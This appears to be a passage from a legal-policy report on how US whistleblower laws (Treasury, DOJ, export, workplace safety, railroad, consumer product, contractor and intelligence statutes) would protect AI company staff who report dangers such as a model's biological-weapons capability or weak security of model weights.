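The Treasury Department's programme (31 U.S.C. § 5323) offers workers much more. It pays 10% to 30% of the penalties collected when these exceed $1 million, the same range as the SEC's programme. It covers the Bank Secrecy Act, which requires financial firms to guard against money laundering, and the main sanctions statutes, including the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, on which most US sanctions programmes rest. It does not cover the Export Control Reform Act. However, a chip smuggler may well break both export and sanctions laws, for example by selling to a company under sanctions.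 An award can then also draw on the penalties in a related export case, but only if the tip first leads to a successful case under one of the statutes the programme covers.

Section 5323 also bars retaliation against employees who report to a supervisor, a federal agency or a member of Congress, even when reporting problems is part of their job. Employees must reasonably believe that someone broke a law within the Treasury's jurisdiction or one of the criminal money laundering statutes. They have only 90 days to complain to the Labor Department, but they can go to federal court if the department has not ruled within 180 days, and they can recover double back pay. An AI worker who reports a sanctions concern is therefore much better protected than one who reports an export concern, even though both may be reporting the same shipment.

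The Justice Department pays for tips about corporate crime under a three-year pilot programme that began in August 2024. Awards come from assets that the offender forfeits, and the department can decide not to pay. Cleary Gottlieb's *Whistleblowing in Focus* (2026) explains that the programme first covered financial crime, bribery and healthcare offences. In May 2025 the department added sanctions offences and trade, tariff and customs fraud, among other subjects. Export-control offences are not listed by name, so a tip about smuggling may qualify only if the case also involves sanctions or false customs papers. The department received more than 300 tips in the four months after the expansion and found that almost 40% merited further investigation.

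Because the pilot is a department policy and not a statute, it gives workers no right to sue over retaliation. A separate federal law makes it a crime to interfere with someone's livelihood because they gave a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. That law could cover a tip to BIS's agents, but only a prosecutor can bring the charge, and a conviction would not restore the worker's job.

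The pilot also gives workers a reason to go to the government first. The department pays only for information it does not already have, and a company that reports itself within 120 days of an internal complaint can still escape prosecution. Debevoise warns its corporate clients that employees may therefore skip the internal channel. The department may, however, increase an award for someone who reported internally. A newer Justice Department programme does not help with exports. *New $25 million whistleblower program promises big payouts sooner, DOJ says* (Viviani, 2026) describes it as covering certain healthcare offences and fraud on government programmes.

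### The Stop Stealing our Chips Act

In April 2025, Republican Senator Mike Rounds and Democratic Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill to give BIS a paid whistleblower programme like the SEC's. The Senate passed it on May 20, 2026. Representative Tom Kean introduced a House version in November 2025, and a committee approved it in April 2026, according to the bill tracker CongressDocket's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act* (2025). The House had not yet passed the Senate's bill in June 2026, according to whistleblower.law's *The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act Would Close a Critical Whistleblower Gap* (2026), and there is no sign that it has become law since. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

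Under the U.S. Senate's *Stop Stealing our Chips Act*, BIS could pay a whistleblower 10% to 30% of the fine it collects, however small the case. Foreign citizens would qualify. BIS would have 60 days to decide whether a report is credible and, if so, open an investigation. It would also have to update the whistleblower at least every 90 days. Few existing channels offer whistleblowers as much. One weakness is that awards would be discretionary (BIS "may" pay them), whereas the SEC must pay anyone who meets its conditions.

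The bill would also bar retaliation. A worker could sue in federal court, usually within six years, for reinstatement and double back pay. The bill would protect reports of a possible violation unless the worker knew the information was false, which is an easier test to meet than reasonable belief.

However, the drafters may have repeated a mistake from Dodd-Frank. The bill forbids employers from punishing a "whistleblower" for reporting violations internally, but defines a whistleblower as someone who provides information to the Secretary of Commerce. The Supreme Court read a very similar definition literally in Digital Realty, so an engineer who is fired after emailing the compliance team about a suspicious chip order, but before contacting the government, could well have no claim. The House could fix this with a short amendment.

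The bill would also generally deny awards to people who learned of the violation through compliance or audit work, unless they first reported it internally and then waited 120 days. They could skip the wait if they reasonably believed that disclosure was necessary to stop conduct likely to cause "significant financial harm", or that the company was obstructing an investigation. The first exception mentions only financial harm, which is strange for a bill about national security.

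The *Issue Brief* from IAPS, a think tank that supports the bill, argues that BIS's enforcement is seriously lacking and that the programme would probably pay for itself through new penalties. The SEC's record makes the claim about penalties plausible, but BIS would need enough investigators to follow up the tips. The bill covers only possible violations of export law, so it would not apply to reports of risks from lawful conduct.

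### Why the test case fails

If the company releases its dangerous model only to customers in the United States, no technology leaves the country, and the model's ability to help with biological weapons does not make a domestic sale an export. The tester can still warn BIS but has no violation to report.

Most developers sell access around the world, but this usually does not count as an export. According to an alert from the law firm Wiley, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS has historically held that a company can let foreigners remotely use software on an American server without exporting anything, as long as they cannot download the software and do not receive any code or controlled technology.

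Under the last condition, the tester could argue that the company might have exported controlled technology if its model wrote out that technology for a user abroad, since the export regulations control some technology for producing dangerous pathogens. This would be a novel case. The regulations exempt published information, and the company would reply that its model had only assembled what was already in the scientific literature. A tester who had seen the model produce controlled technology that was not public would have a reasonable claim, but most test results would not establish that.

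Nor does the test result trigger the catch-all rule on biological weapons. The rule depends on the exporter's knowledge, which includes awareness of a high probability, but the company has to know something about how a particular export will be used. The tester has shown that the model could help an unidentified person. (BIS issued guidance in May 2025 on exporting chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction. It too depends on knowledge of the model's end use, as Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* explains.)

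The company could even publish the weights. Putting software online for foreigners to download ordinarily counts as an export, but the regulations generally do not cover software that anyone may download and pass on. A developer may therefore need a licence to send a dangerous model's weights privately to a company on the Entity List, but not to publish the same weights online.

The tester would have a suspected export violation to report to BIS if the company, to serve its Asian customers faster, copied the unpublished weights to a data centre run by a firm on the Entity List without the required licence. The trade secret immunity would cover a confidential report, because the tester would suspect that someone broke the law. But federal export law would still not protect their job, so the employee in San Francisco would have to rely on California's statute.

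Alternatively, suppose the weights stay in the United States and the company knowingly sells model access to a research institute under Treasury sanctions. Sanctions generally forbid services as well as goods, so it does not matter that the institute never downloads the model. Section 5323 would protect the tester even if they only emailed a manager about the sale, and they could receive an award if the case led to large enough penalties.

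In both versions, the authorities would investigate the foreign customer, not the test result. The company could end the relationship, pay a fine and release the model to everyone else as planned.

### Weak security

Poor security may be the most serious danger that export law misses. An engineer might discover that dozens of contractors can copy the test-case model's weights with a single shared password, and that managers know but have decided to fix it after the launch. A foreign intelligence service that took the weights could remove the safeguards and use the model's biological knowledge freely. The developer could not retrieve the stolen copy or switch it off.

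Export law restricts what a company sends or releases, so it generally doesn't cover a failure to prevent the theft of model weights. The diffusion rule would not have changed this much. Its security conditions applied mainly to weights stored outside the United States, so a developer that kept its weights on a poorly protected server in the United States would have had little risk of violating it. Trade secret law gives a company a reason to protect its weights, but carelessness alone is not an offence.

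The engineer could warn the FBI or the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA. Neither has general power to make a private AI developer secure its servers, and the engineer might have less legal protection than someone who reports a small unlicensed shipment. The trade secret immunity would apply only if the engineer suspected a violation of law. The situation would be different if the company had lied to investors about its security or broken a promise to a government customer, or if foreign staff had actually opened badly protected files containing controlled chip technology, which could be an unlicensed deemed export.

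The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, proposed in Congress, would cover reports of security failures that could let outsiders acquire advanced AI technology (Mainoo and Mukhi, 2026, *Whistleblowing in Focus*).

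## Workplace safety law

Under the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970, a worker can complain about a danger without alleging that anyone broke a rule. The act covers almost every private employer in the United States, so it may be more useful to AI safety staff than securities or export law, but only for dangers that people face at work.

### The general duty and section 11(c)

OSHA writes and enforces detailed safety standards under the Occupational Safety and Health Act. For hazards that no standard covers, the act's general duty clause requires employers to keep the workplace free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause their employees death or serious physical harm. A hazard counts as recognised if the employer or its industry knows about it, so the clause can cover a new kind of hazard once managers know about it.

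An employee can ask OSHA to inspect an unsafe workplace, and under OSHA's *Field Operations Manual*, a valid formal complaint normally warrants an inspection. In fiscal 2025, OSHA opened an inquiry within one working day, or an on-site inspection within five, for 99% of worker complaints.

Section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act forbids retaliation against employees who complain about workplace safety or health. According to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act)*, this protection covers complaints to OSHA, to a fire or health department, or to a manager, even from someone whose job is to find hazards. It also covers talking to the news media about an unsafe workplace, whereas Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect the Boeing auditors who spoke to the media. Employees may refuse a task only if they reasonably fear death or serious injury,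 have no reasonable alternative and no time to call in OSHA, and have, where possible, asked the employer to fix the problem.

The law's weakness is in enforcement. The statute, reproduced in OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Act (OSH Act), Section 11(c)*, gives an employee only 30 days to file a retaliation complaint. According to the National Law Review, the head of OSHA urged senators in 2014 to consider a longer deadline, but Congress has not changed it. If the Labor Department finds retaliation, it can sue the employer for reinstatement and back pay. The employee has no right to sue, so if the department declines, they can only ask OSHA to review the decision. They must also show that the employer would not have punished them but for their safety complaint, which is harder than showing that the complaint was a contributing factor.

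California runs its own workplace safety programme, the largest of any state according to OSHA (2025). Section 6310 of the state's Labor Code forbids retaliation against employees who complain about unsafe working conditions to their employer, to the state safety agency or to another agency responsible for employee safety. Employees who face retaliation have a year to file a complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner, and they can also sue. For the employee in San Francisco, section 6310 avoids the two worst features of section 11(c), the short filing deadline and the lack of a right to sue. Like section 11(c), however, it concerns conditions in the worker's own employment.

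### Whose safety counts

The tester in the test case has found a danger to the public. OSHA's *Complaints under or related to the Act*, the regulation that interprets section 11(c), excludes complaints "touching only upon general public safety and health". A biological attack could kill the company's staff too, but they would face that danger as members of the public, wherever they worked. OSHA would therefore almost certainly reject an argument that the tester's complaint is not "only" about public safety. The company could fire the tester for the warning without violating section 11(c) or section 6310.

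If the company checks the model's biological instructions in its own laboratory, staff who handle a dangerous pathogen face a hazard at work, and the act would protect a tester who complained about the ventilation. The company could resolve that complaint by fixing the ventilation and still release the model.

Suppose instead that the model controls a robot arm in the company's workshop, and the tester finds that the arm sometimes keeps moving after a person steps within reach. Managers know about the problem but keep using the arm. In this case, an email to a manager is enough to protect the tester from retaliation, and the tester does not have to identify a standard that the company has broken. The managers' knowledge also helps because it shows that the hazard is recognised. OSHA can inspect the workshop, fine the company, require a repair and, if the danger is imminent, ask a court to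 stop the machine. The fines are small (at most $16,550 for a serious violation in 2025), so the repair order would matter far more to a frontier developer.

Section 11(c) also covers concerns about other companies' workers. OSHA gives the example of a toxicologist at a chemical manufacturer who objects that a product's label lacks required information. A tester who warns that the company's robots will injure a customer's warehouse staff is in a similar position. The section probably does not protect a tester who warns that the robots will run over pedestrians, regardless of how many people are at risk.

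Section 11(c) protects only employees, so the contractor in New York qualifies if a testing firm employs them but not if they are self-employed. The section forbids retaliation by any "person", so the developer could also be liable if it pressed the firm to dismiss the contractor. The researcher in London cannot use the act, which applies only to workplaces in the United States.

### Complaints by a group

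The National Labor Relations Act has a similar limit. It protects employees who act together to improve their pay or working conditions, whether or not they have a union. In NLRB v. Washington Aluminum (1962), the Supreme Court held that the act protected seven workers who walked out of a bitterly cold machine shop. It also protects an employee who acts alone to speak for colleagues or try to organise them. The act excludes supervisors and independent contractors. Employees cannot sue under it, but they have six months to file a charge with the National Labor Relations Board, whose general counsel decides whether to pursue the charge.

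Workers who jointly protest a danger to other people are usually not protected. In Waters of Orchard Park (2004), the board refused to protect two nurses who had called a state hotline about excessive heat in a nursing home, because they were concerned for the residents and not about their own working conditions. Testers who jointly oppose the release of a dangerous model would be in much the same position.

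Employees who disclose AI safety risks would have a stronger claim if they also complained about their own contracts, because the confidentiality agreements and vested equity at issue in the "Right to Warn" letter are terms of employment. Encode's *Whistleblower Protections*, a guide for AI staff, cites the National Labor Relations Board's McLaren Macomb decision, which found that a Michigan hospital had broken the law by offering severance agreements with broad confidentiality and non-disparagement terms.

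### The railroad law

OSHA also investigates retaliation complaints under 24 other federal statutes, on subjects including food safety, pollution, financial fraud and transport. Conn Maciel Carey's *Proposed Changes to DOL’s Administration of Whistleblower Protections* describes the usual steps. Investigators check that the complaint meets the basic legal requirements, ask the employer for its account and let the worker respond. They may then interview witnesses and review documents, and OSHA sometimes offers mediation.

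Most of these statutes require reports to concern a violation of law. The Federal Railroad Safety Act is the most useful exception for AI because it has rules both with and without this requirement. One subsection protects employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal railroad safety law. The next protects "reporting, in good faith, a hazardous safety or security condition", and it doesn't mention a violation or limit the hazard to one that threatens workers.

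Two federal appeals courts read the second rule broadly in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Courts Clarify Federal Railroad Safety Act Employee Protection* (2022). Cody Ziparo, a train conductor at CSX, complained that supervisors were pressing staff to falsify tracking data, causing dangerous stress and distraction. A trial judge ruled that no jury could find this belief reasonable, and that a hazard had to be physical. The appeals court disagreed on both points. It held that an honest belief is enough, because Congress had required reasonableness elsewhere in the same section but not in this rule. The other court also held that an honest belief is enough, in the case of a track inspector who worried that a seat belt would stop him from jumping clear of an oncoming train. An unreasonable belief can still hurt a worker's case, since a jury may doubt that the worker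 sincerely held it.

The law sets a stricter test for employees who refuse to act. Those responsible for inspecting or repairing track and equipment may refuse to authorise its use only if a reasonable person would see an imminent danger of death or serious injury and no time to remove it another way. Of the situations the statute covers, this is the closest to a safety tester refusing to sign off on an AI model.

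The full text, in OSHA's *Federal Railroad Safety Act (FRSA)*, gives workers much stronger rights than section 11(c):

- They have 180 days to file a complaint, and the burden of proof is the same favourable one as under Sarbanes-Oxley.
- If the Labor Department has not issued a final decision within 210 days, they can take the case to a federal jury.
- They can recover their job, back pay with interest, other losses and legal fees, plus up to $250,000 in punitive damages.
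- No agreement or condition of employment can waive these rights.

A federal administrative law judge ordered CSX to reinstate two workers it had fired for reporting safety concerns and to pay them a total of $453,510, according to EHS Daily Advisor.

If a law with the same wording covered AI companies, the tester in the test case would have a good claim, because they honestly believe that the model is dangerous. They would not have to prove that an attack is likely, or even that their fear is reasonable. But an AI version would need to state that a hazardous condition includes a model's capabilities and its foreseeable misuse, both before and after release. A railway hazard is usually on the carrier's own tracks or trains, whereas the danger from a model may depend on what a stranger does with it. An AI version would also need to bind contractors. The railroad law's rule on violations binds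 them, but its rule on hazards binds only carriers and their officers and employees.

An AI statute would also have to address trade secrets. A rail worker who reports a broken signal rarely reveals anything valuable, but a tester's report might contain details of an unreleased model. Because the federal trade secret immunity requires a suspected violation of law, the statute would have to add its own permission to disclose. It would also have to name a recipient for reports, which the railroad law's rule on hazards does not do. LawAI recommends borrowing another part of the railroad law, which requires the Department of Homeland Security to set up a process for anyone to report security problems. The department must review each report and take appropriate steps. LawAI thinks an official channel for AI risks would partly address the industry's concerns about secrecy, especially if the law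 protected only reports made through that channel. That seems a fair compromise, provided the office receiving the reports has the staff and expertise to assess them.

An agency's power to act on a report is the hardest part of workplace safety law to copy for AI. The Department of Transportation can issue an emergency order against an unsafe railroad practice even if the practice breaks no regulation. No federal agency has a comparable general power over AI models, so a law that copied only the employment protections would protect the job of a tester who reported a risk but would not let an agency stop the model's release.

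### Consumer products

Product safety law might cover some AI products. Section 2087 of title 15, reproduced in OSHA's *Consumer Product Safety Improvement Act (CPSIA)*, protects employees of manufacturers, distributors and retailers who report a suspected violation to their employer, the federal government or a state attorney general. It applies even when reporting is part of their ordinary duties, which makes it useful to safety testers.

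The law covers only reports of violations, but a separate duty on companies makes this requirement easier to meet. A company that learns that a product it has sold creates an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death must immediately tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission. If managers know about such a danger and don't report it, that is a violation, and an employee can report it. A worker would therefore have a good claim if managers knew that the company's home robot sometimes knocked pans of boiling water off the stove and didn't tell the commission. The commission can also order a recall, so this is one of the few American channels where the recipient of a report can take a dangerous product off the market.

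A chatbot is much less clearly a consumer product. OSHA's *Whistleblower Protection for Consumer Product Industry Workers* describes a consumer product as generally any "article", or component of one, for sale to consumers or for their personal use. Software inside a robot or toy is arguably a component. A model that people reach through a website is harder to call an article, and the question is unsettled. Even if the tester won that argument, the duty to notify the commission does not begin until the company distributes the product, so a warning before release would come too early. The company would also argue that the law concerns injuries from using a product, not crimes that someone commits with its help.

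### How retaliation complaints fare

OSHA received 14,125 retaliation complaints in fiscal 2025 and docketed 3,352 of them, meaning that it accepted them for investigation. It completed 3,245 investigations. The latest breakdown of outcomes on OSHA's statistics page is for fiscal 2023:

| Law | Decided | Upheld | Settled | Dismissed | Withdrawn | Moved to court |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Section 11(c) | 2,688 | 12 | 675 | 1,550 | 451 | 0 |
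| Federal Railroad Safety Act | 177 | 1 | 31 | 110 | 20 | 15 |
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 114 | 2 | 17 | 73 | 10 | 12 |
| Consumer product safety | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| All 25 statutes | 3,649 | 23 | 868 | 2,154 | 562 | 42 |

OSHA upheld fewer than 1% of complaints, but that figure alone is misleading because employers who expect to lose have good reason to settle. About 24% of complaints were either settled or upheld. If a similar share of the 2025 cases end that way, only around 6% of the people who complained to OSHA that year will get a settlement or a ruling in their favour. Many of the others brought complaints that OSHA had no power to hear.

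The average pending OSHA whistleblower case was 151 days old in fiscal 2025, down from 187 the year before but still above the 90 days that section 11(c) allows for a decision. The average fell even though OSHA had fewer whistleblower staff, with 114 in 2025 compared with 145 in 2023, according to Conn Maciel Carey. OSHA does not report how long a typical case takes from start to finish.

In its budget request for fiscal 2027, OSHA proposed to keep only the section 11(c) cases and move those under the other 24 statutes, along with 38 staff, to a new Office of Civil Rights in the Labor Department. The agency argues that these other cases, about 30% of the complaints it receives, slow down its work on workplace safety. Richard Miller, a former labour policy director for House Democrats, predicted in Bloomberg Law's *Trump’s DOL Civil Rights Office Plan Sparks Efficiency Concerns* (2026) that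 the transferred cases "are going to rot". The outcome may be less bad, since staff would move roughly in proportion to the caseload, but the new office would also have several unrelated jobs. The plan matters for AI workers because the proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would send their retaliation complaints to the Labor Department too.

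## Government contractors and classified information

Congress has extended the danger standard from federal employees to the staff of companies that hold federal contracts or grants. Several frontier developers sell to the government, so this extension may be the closest existing federal law comes to protecting the tester in the test case. How much it helps depends on how a court would apply "substantial and specific danger" to a harm that may never happen.

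### How courts apply the danger standard

The Civil Service Reform Act of 1978 introduced the phrase "substantial and specific danger to public health or safety" into federal law. A Senate committee explained that the law would not protect an Environmental Protection Agency employee who complained in general terms that the agency did too little for the environment, but would protect a Nuclear Regulatory Commission engineer who said that a reactor's cooling system was inadequate.

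The leading case on disclosures of danger to public safety is the Federal Circuit's *Chambers v. Department of Interior* (2008). Teresa Chambers, the chief of the US Park Police, told a reporter and a congressional staffer in 2003 that her force had too few officers to keep the public safe, and her agency fired her the next year. The Merit Systems Protection Board rejected her claim because reasonable people could disagree about the police budget. The court said that test applied to gross mismanagement, and that someone who criticises a policy may also disclose a danger it creates. It told the board to consider the likelihood, timing and nature of the harm instead.

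The case returned to the Federal Circuit two years later, and *Chambers v. DOI* (2010) settled that the law protected at least one of her statements. She had said that traffic accidents had increased on a parkway that often had two officers on patrol instead of the recommended four, which identified both a harm that had already happened and its cause. The law did not protect her disclosure of how much money she had requested, because the figure alone revealed no danger. The board ordered her reinstatement with back pay in January 2011 (JURIST, *Employee protection board orders reinstatement of US Park Police chief*, 2011), seven years after the agency put her on leave.

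Her report concerned traffic accidents, which were certain but ordinary, whereas the tester's would concern a biological attack that would be catastrophic but may never happen. The company's lawyers could argue that this danger is too speculative for the report to be protected. The Federal Circuit wrote in 2008 that a danger that could cause harm only "under speculative or improbable conditions" should not earn protection, and it cited an earlier decision against protecting reports of "a danger only potentially arising in the future". Somebody would have to want to carry out an attack, get past the model's safeguards, obtain the materials and succeed in the laboratory, and nobody can name the attacker, the place or the date.

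The tester could answer that the Senate's reactor engineer is in much the same position, since a reactor with a poor cooling system may run for years without an accident. The board has also protected a warning that depended on what an enemy might do. In a case that the Federal Circuit cited in 2010, a designer of body armour complained that real anti-personnel mines were far more powerful than the threat he had been told to design for. He couldn't predict which soldiers would be hurt, but he could identify a specific product and how it fell short. Similarly, the tester can identify a specific model, a test result and a release date.

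It is less clear whether a very severe harm can make up for a low probability. If releasing the model creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of an attack that kills 100,000 people, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, probably far more than two missing officers on a parkway would cause. But the court did not tell judges to multiply probability by severity, and the statute requires a danger to be specific as well as substantial. On a strict reading, a danger that is too improbable to be specific does not qualify, however many people it could kill. A more flexible judge could note that the court described only a "variety of factors" to guide the decision, and could take a 1 in 1,000 chance seriously when so many lives are at stake.

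The tester seems to have the better argument, mainly because the release is so close. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) is more pessimistic in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*. She expects AI workers to have trouble proving a substantial and specific danger, because the nature and timing of the risks are hard to determine in advance and experts disagree about them. This overstates the burden a little, since a worker needs only a reasonable belief, and the fact that some experts share the worry is evidence that the belief is reasonable. She relays a proposal to protect anyone who reasonably believes that a disclosure would make a catastrophic incident less likely. That wording would end most arguments about specificity, but it would also protect some fairly speculative complaints.

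### The contractor statutes

Section 4712 of Title 41 of the U.S. Code covers most federal contractors. It began as a pilot programme in 2013 and became permanent in 2016. A very similar provision, section 4701 of Title 10, covers contractors for the Defense Department and NASA. Both protect employees of contractors, subcontractors and organisations that receive federal grants, and both include the danger standard.

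The statutes protect a report to any of these recipients:

- a member of Congress or a representative of a congressional committee
- an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a federal agency
- the Government Accountability Office
- a federal employee who oversees or manages the contract
- an authorised official of the Justice Department or another law enforcement agency
- a court or grand jury
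- a manager or other employee of the contractor whose job includes investigating, discovering or addressing misconduct

The list does not include the press, outside safety groups, or most people in government who understand AI. A government scientist who tests models for biological risks does not qualify unless they also oversee the contract. Inside the company, a message to the compliance office counts, but one to the head of the product team may not.

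An employee who suffers a reprisal has three years to complain to the agency's inspector general, far longer than under the workplace safety law. The inspector general must investigate unless the complaint is frivolous, alleges nothing that the statute forbids, or has already been dealt with in another proceeding. The investigation should normally take no more than 180 days. The head of the agency then has 30 days to decide whether to order a remedy, which can include reinstatement, back pay and legal costs. If the agency head refuses, or 210 days pass without an order, the employee can sue the company in federal court and ask for a jury. The burden of proof is about as favourable to the employee as under Sarbanes-Oxley.

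No NDA or other agreement can waive these rights. A company also cannot excuse a reprisal by saying a government official asked for it, unless the official had the authority to order it and left the company no choice. This limit could matter to an AI worker whose criticism embarrasses an important government customer.

On April 30, 2026, the Senate passed a bill to expand protections for contractors' staff. Like the Stop Stealing our Chips Act, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless it becomes law first. For AI workers, the most useful change to the existing statutes would be to specify whether a reported danger must relate to the government's contract.

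### Must the danger concern the contract?

Suppose that the company in the test case sells its chatbot to a federal agency, but the tester works on the commercial version and has never dealt with the government. Section 4712 protects disclosures about five subjects:

- gross mismanagement "of a Federal contract or grant"
- a gross waste "of Federal funds"
- an abuse of authority "relating to a Federal contract or grant"
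- "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety"
- a violation of law "related to a Federal contract" or grant

Of the subjects listed in section 4712, only danger to public health or safety is not tied to federal business. Courts usually presume that Congress had a reason when it put a condition on some items in a list and not on others, which supports reading the statute to cover dangers unrelated to federal business. The argument is stronger under section 4701, which puts danger in its own paragraph, after separate paragraphs about Defense Department and NASA contracts. Neither statute requires the employee to work on the contract.

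Officials sometimes read section 4712 more narrowly. The Small Business Administration's page *Whistleblower Protection Laws* describes the protected disclosures as being "about a Federal grant or contract". The page is not law, but a judge might prefer the narrower reading. Under the broader one, a company that sold the government a single software licence would have to protect any employee who reported a public danger, even one from a product the government never bought. The statute's wording still supports protecting the tester, but anyone who relied on it would be taking a considerable risk. They would be safer mentioning in their report that government staff use the same model.

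It can also be unclear whether an AI company is a contractor. In mid-2025 the Defense Department announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI. In its announcement of the OpenAI deal, the department named a subsidiary, OpenAI Public Sector LLC, and called the deal an "other transaction agreement", which is exempt from most procurement rules. OpenAI could argue that a tester employed elsewhere in the group does not work for the contractor, and that an "other transaction" is not a contract. Staff may have a stronger claim if their company sells to civilian agencies. OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to federal agencies for $1 in August 2025, and section 4712 sets no minimum price. A developer that sells through a reseller could still count as a subcontractor.

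If these arguments succeeded, the employee in San Francisco could take the test result to a congressional committee, and the company could not lawfully fire them for it. Securities, export and workplace safety laws offer no comparable protection on the same facts. The contractor in New York would be covered as an employee of a testing firm working under the federal contract. A self-employed tester would have more difficulty qualifying. The statutes mention "personal services contractors", but the term normally refers to individuals the government itself hires to work much like its own staff. The researcher in London has a weak claim, because American employment statutes generally do not apply abroad unless Congress clearly says so.

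The statutes do much less about the danger itself. They require an inspector general to investigate the reprisal, but nobody on the list of recipients has to investigate the model. An agency could cancel its own purchase, and a congressional committee could demand documents and hold a hearing, but neither could simply order the company to delay the release. The federal trade secret immunity would not cover the tester's report, so the company might sue over the disclosure. The tester would then have to persuade a court that the lawsuit was an illegal reprisal.

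### The classified route

Both contractor statutes exclude the intelligence community, a group of 18 agencies that includes the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA). The statutes do not protect a contractor's employee if the disclosure relates to an intelligence agency's activities, or if the employee discovered the information while working for one.

Congress created a separate four-step procedure for these workers in the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998. The act gave employees and contractors a secure way to take an "urgent concern" to Congress but, despite its name, did not originally forbid retaliation. PolicyRisk's *Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* reproduces the current rules for the inspector general who covers all the agencies, and a parallel section of the U.S. Code covers complaints to the inspectors general of individual departments.

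1. The employee reports the concern to the inspector general in writing. If that is not feasible, the inspector general must write down an oral complaint.
2. Once the employee confirms that they intend to tell Congress, the inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible.
3. If it does, the inspector general sends it to the Director of National Intelligence, who has seven days to forward it to the House and Senate intelligence committees.
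4. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may contact the committees directly. They must first notify the Director, through the inspector general, and then obtain and follow the Director's instructions for doing so securely.

The main kind of urgent concern is a "serious or flagrant problem, abuse, violation of law or Executive order, or deficiency" in the funding, administration or operation of a federal intelligence activity. A problem or deficiency need not break any law, but it must be a matter of national security and more than a difference of opinion about policy. False statements to Congress about intelligence activities also count, as do reprisals against people who report urgent concerns.

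In 2019, an inspector general treated a complaint about President Trump's phone call with a foreign leader as urgent. The Justice Department's *"Urgent Concern" Determination by the Inspector General of the Intelligence Community* (2019) concluded that the call was not an intelligence activity under the Director's authority, so the Director did not have to send the complaint to Congress. Congress responded in the intelligence act for fiscal 2022 by giving inspectors general the sole authority within the executive branch to decide which concerns are urgent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Provisions*. No court can review the decision. The concern must still relate to an intelligence activity, which is the main obstacle for an AI worker.

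### A complaint that took nine months

In May 2025 an anonymous government insider filed a complaint about the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard. The complaint alleged that distribution of a highly classified report had been restricted for political reasons, and that an agency lawyer had failed to report a possible crime. *Whistleblower complaint centers on sharing of classified intelligence* (Bertrand, 2026) describes what happened next, based on the inspector general's letter to Congress.

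Tamara Johnson, the inspector general at the time, decided in June that the allegations would be an urgent concern if true. She then found that the first allegation did not appear credible, and she could not assess the second. The whistleblower chose to go to Congress directly, which required security instructions from Gabbard's office. The inspector general's staff asked for the instructions at least once a month. Johnson's successor, Christopher Fox, raised the matter with Gabbard in December, and she told him she had not known about it.

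Eight senior members of Congress saw a redacted version of the complaint in early February 2026. Three weeks later, the whistleblower still had no instructions for meeting the committees, according to *Warner, Himes Demand Answers from DNI on Delayed Whistleblower Complaint* (2026), from Senator Mark Warner's office. The office of Director of National Intelligence Tulsi Gabbard had also declined to hand over the full intelligence report behind the complaint, citing executive privilege.

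*Republicans reject complaint about Gabbard as Democrats question time it took* (Klepper, 2026) reports that Gabbard's office denied any wrongdoing and said the classified details had required an extensive legal and security review. The Republican chairmen of both committees rejected the complaint, which one of them called an attempt to smear her. Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate committee, said the law clearly required her to send it within 21 days. His reading is open to doubt, because the 21 days combine the inspector general's 14 and the Director's seven, and it is unclear whether they apply when the inspector general does not find a complaint credible. In that situation the statute lets the employee approach Congress directly, but it sets no deadline for the security instructions. Gabbard's office could therefore hold up a complaint about her for months without clearly missing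 a deadline.

The Senate Intelligence Committee has proposed a remedy in section 306 of its *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), which it sent to the full Senate in May. Inspectors general would have to give whistleblowers the security guidance within seven days, according to the committee's *Report to Accompany S. 4615, Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*.

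A faster timetable would not help someone whose complaint the inspector general considers non-urgent. Fox told lawmakers that he would have considered this complaint non-urgent but had respected his predecessor's decision. If he had been in office a few months earlier, the complaint would never have reached lawmakers through this procedure (Newsday, 2026).

### Reprisals, clearances and leaks

Congress added protection against retaliation later. Section 3234 of Title 50 of the U.S. Code prohibits intelligence agencies from punishing an employee for a lawful disclosure to a supervisor, an inspector general, the Director of National Intelligence or a member of an intelligence committee, among others. Since 2018 it has also covered contractors' employees. The section includes the danger standard, so a disclosure can qualify without being an urgent concern. But it gives workers no right to sue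 and leaves enforcement to the President. A worker who accuses an agency of retaliation must therefore rely on other executive branch officials to investigate and provide a remedy.

An agency can also end a worker's career by revoking a security clearance, since the employer may then dismiss the worker if the job requires one. Section 3341(j) of the same title forbids an agency to do this because of a protected disclosure. According to ODNI's page *Making Lawful Disclosures*, inspectors general must investigate alleged reprisals of this kind. However, the revocation stands if the agency can demonstrate that it would have done the same without the disclosure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protections* (2019). This may not be very hard to demonstrate, because clearances depend on broad judgments about trustworthiness.

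Courts offer little help in disputes over security clearances. In Department of the Navy v. Egan (1988), the Supreme Court held that the Merit Systems Protection Board could not review the substance of a decision to deny a clearance. Sections 3234 and 3341(j) also do not protect government employees whom an agency dismisses under certain national security powers, provided that the agency notifies the intelligence committees within 30 days.

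Someone who takes classified information to a journalist or a safety group has none of these protections. Under the Espionage Act, wilfully giving national defence information to someone not entitled to receive it is punishable by up to ten years in prison for each offence, and the act has no exception for disclosures in the public interest. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced to more than five years in 2018 for sending a news site one classified report about Russian interference in American elections. Intelligence agencies must tell Congress every six months how many leaks to the media they have investigated and how many they have referred for criminal investigation.

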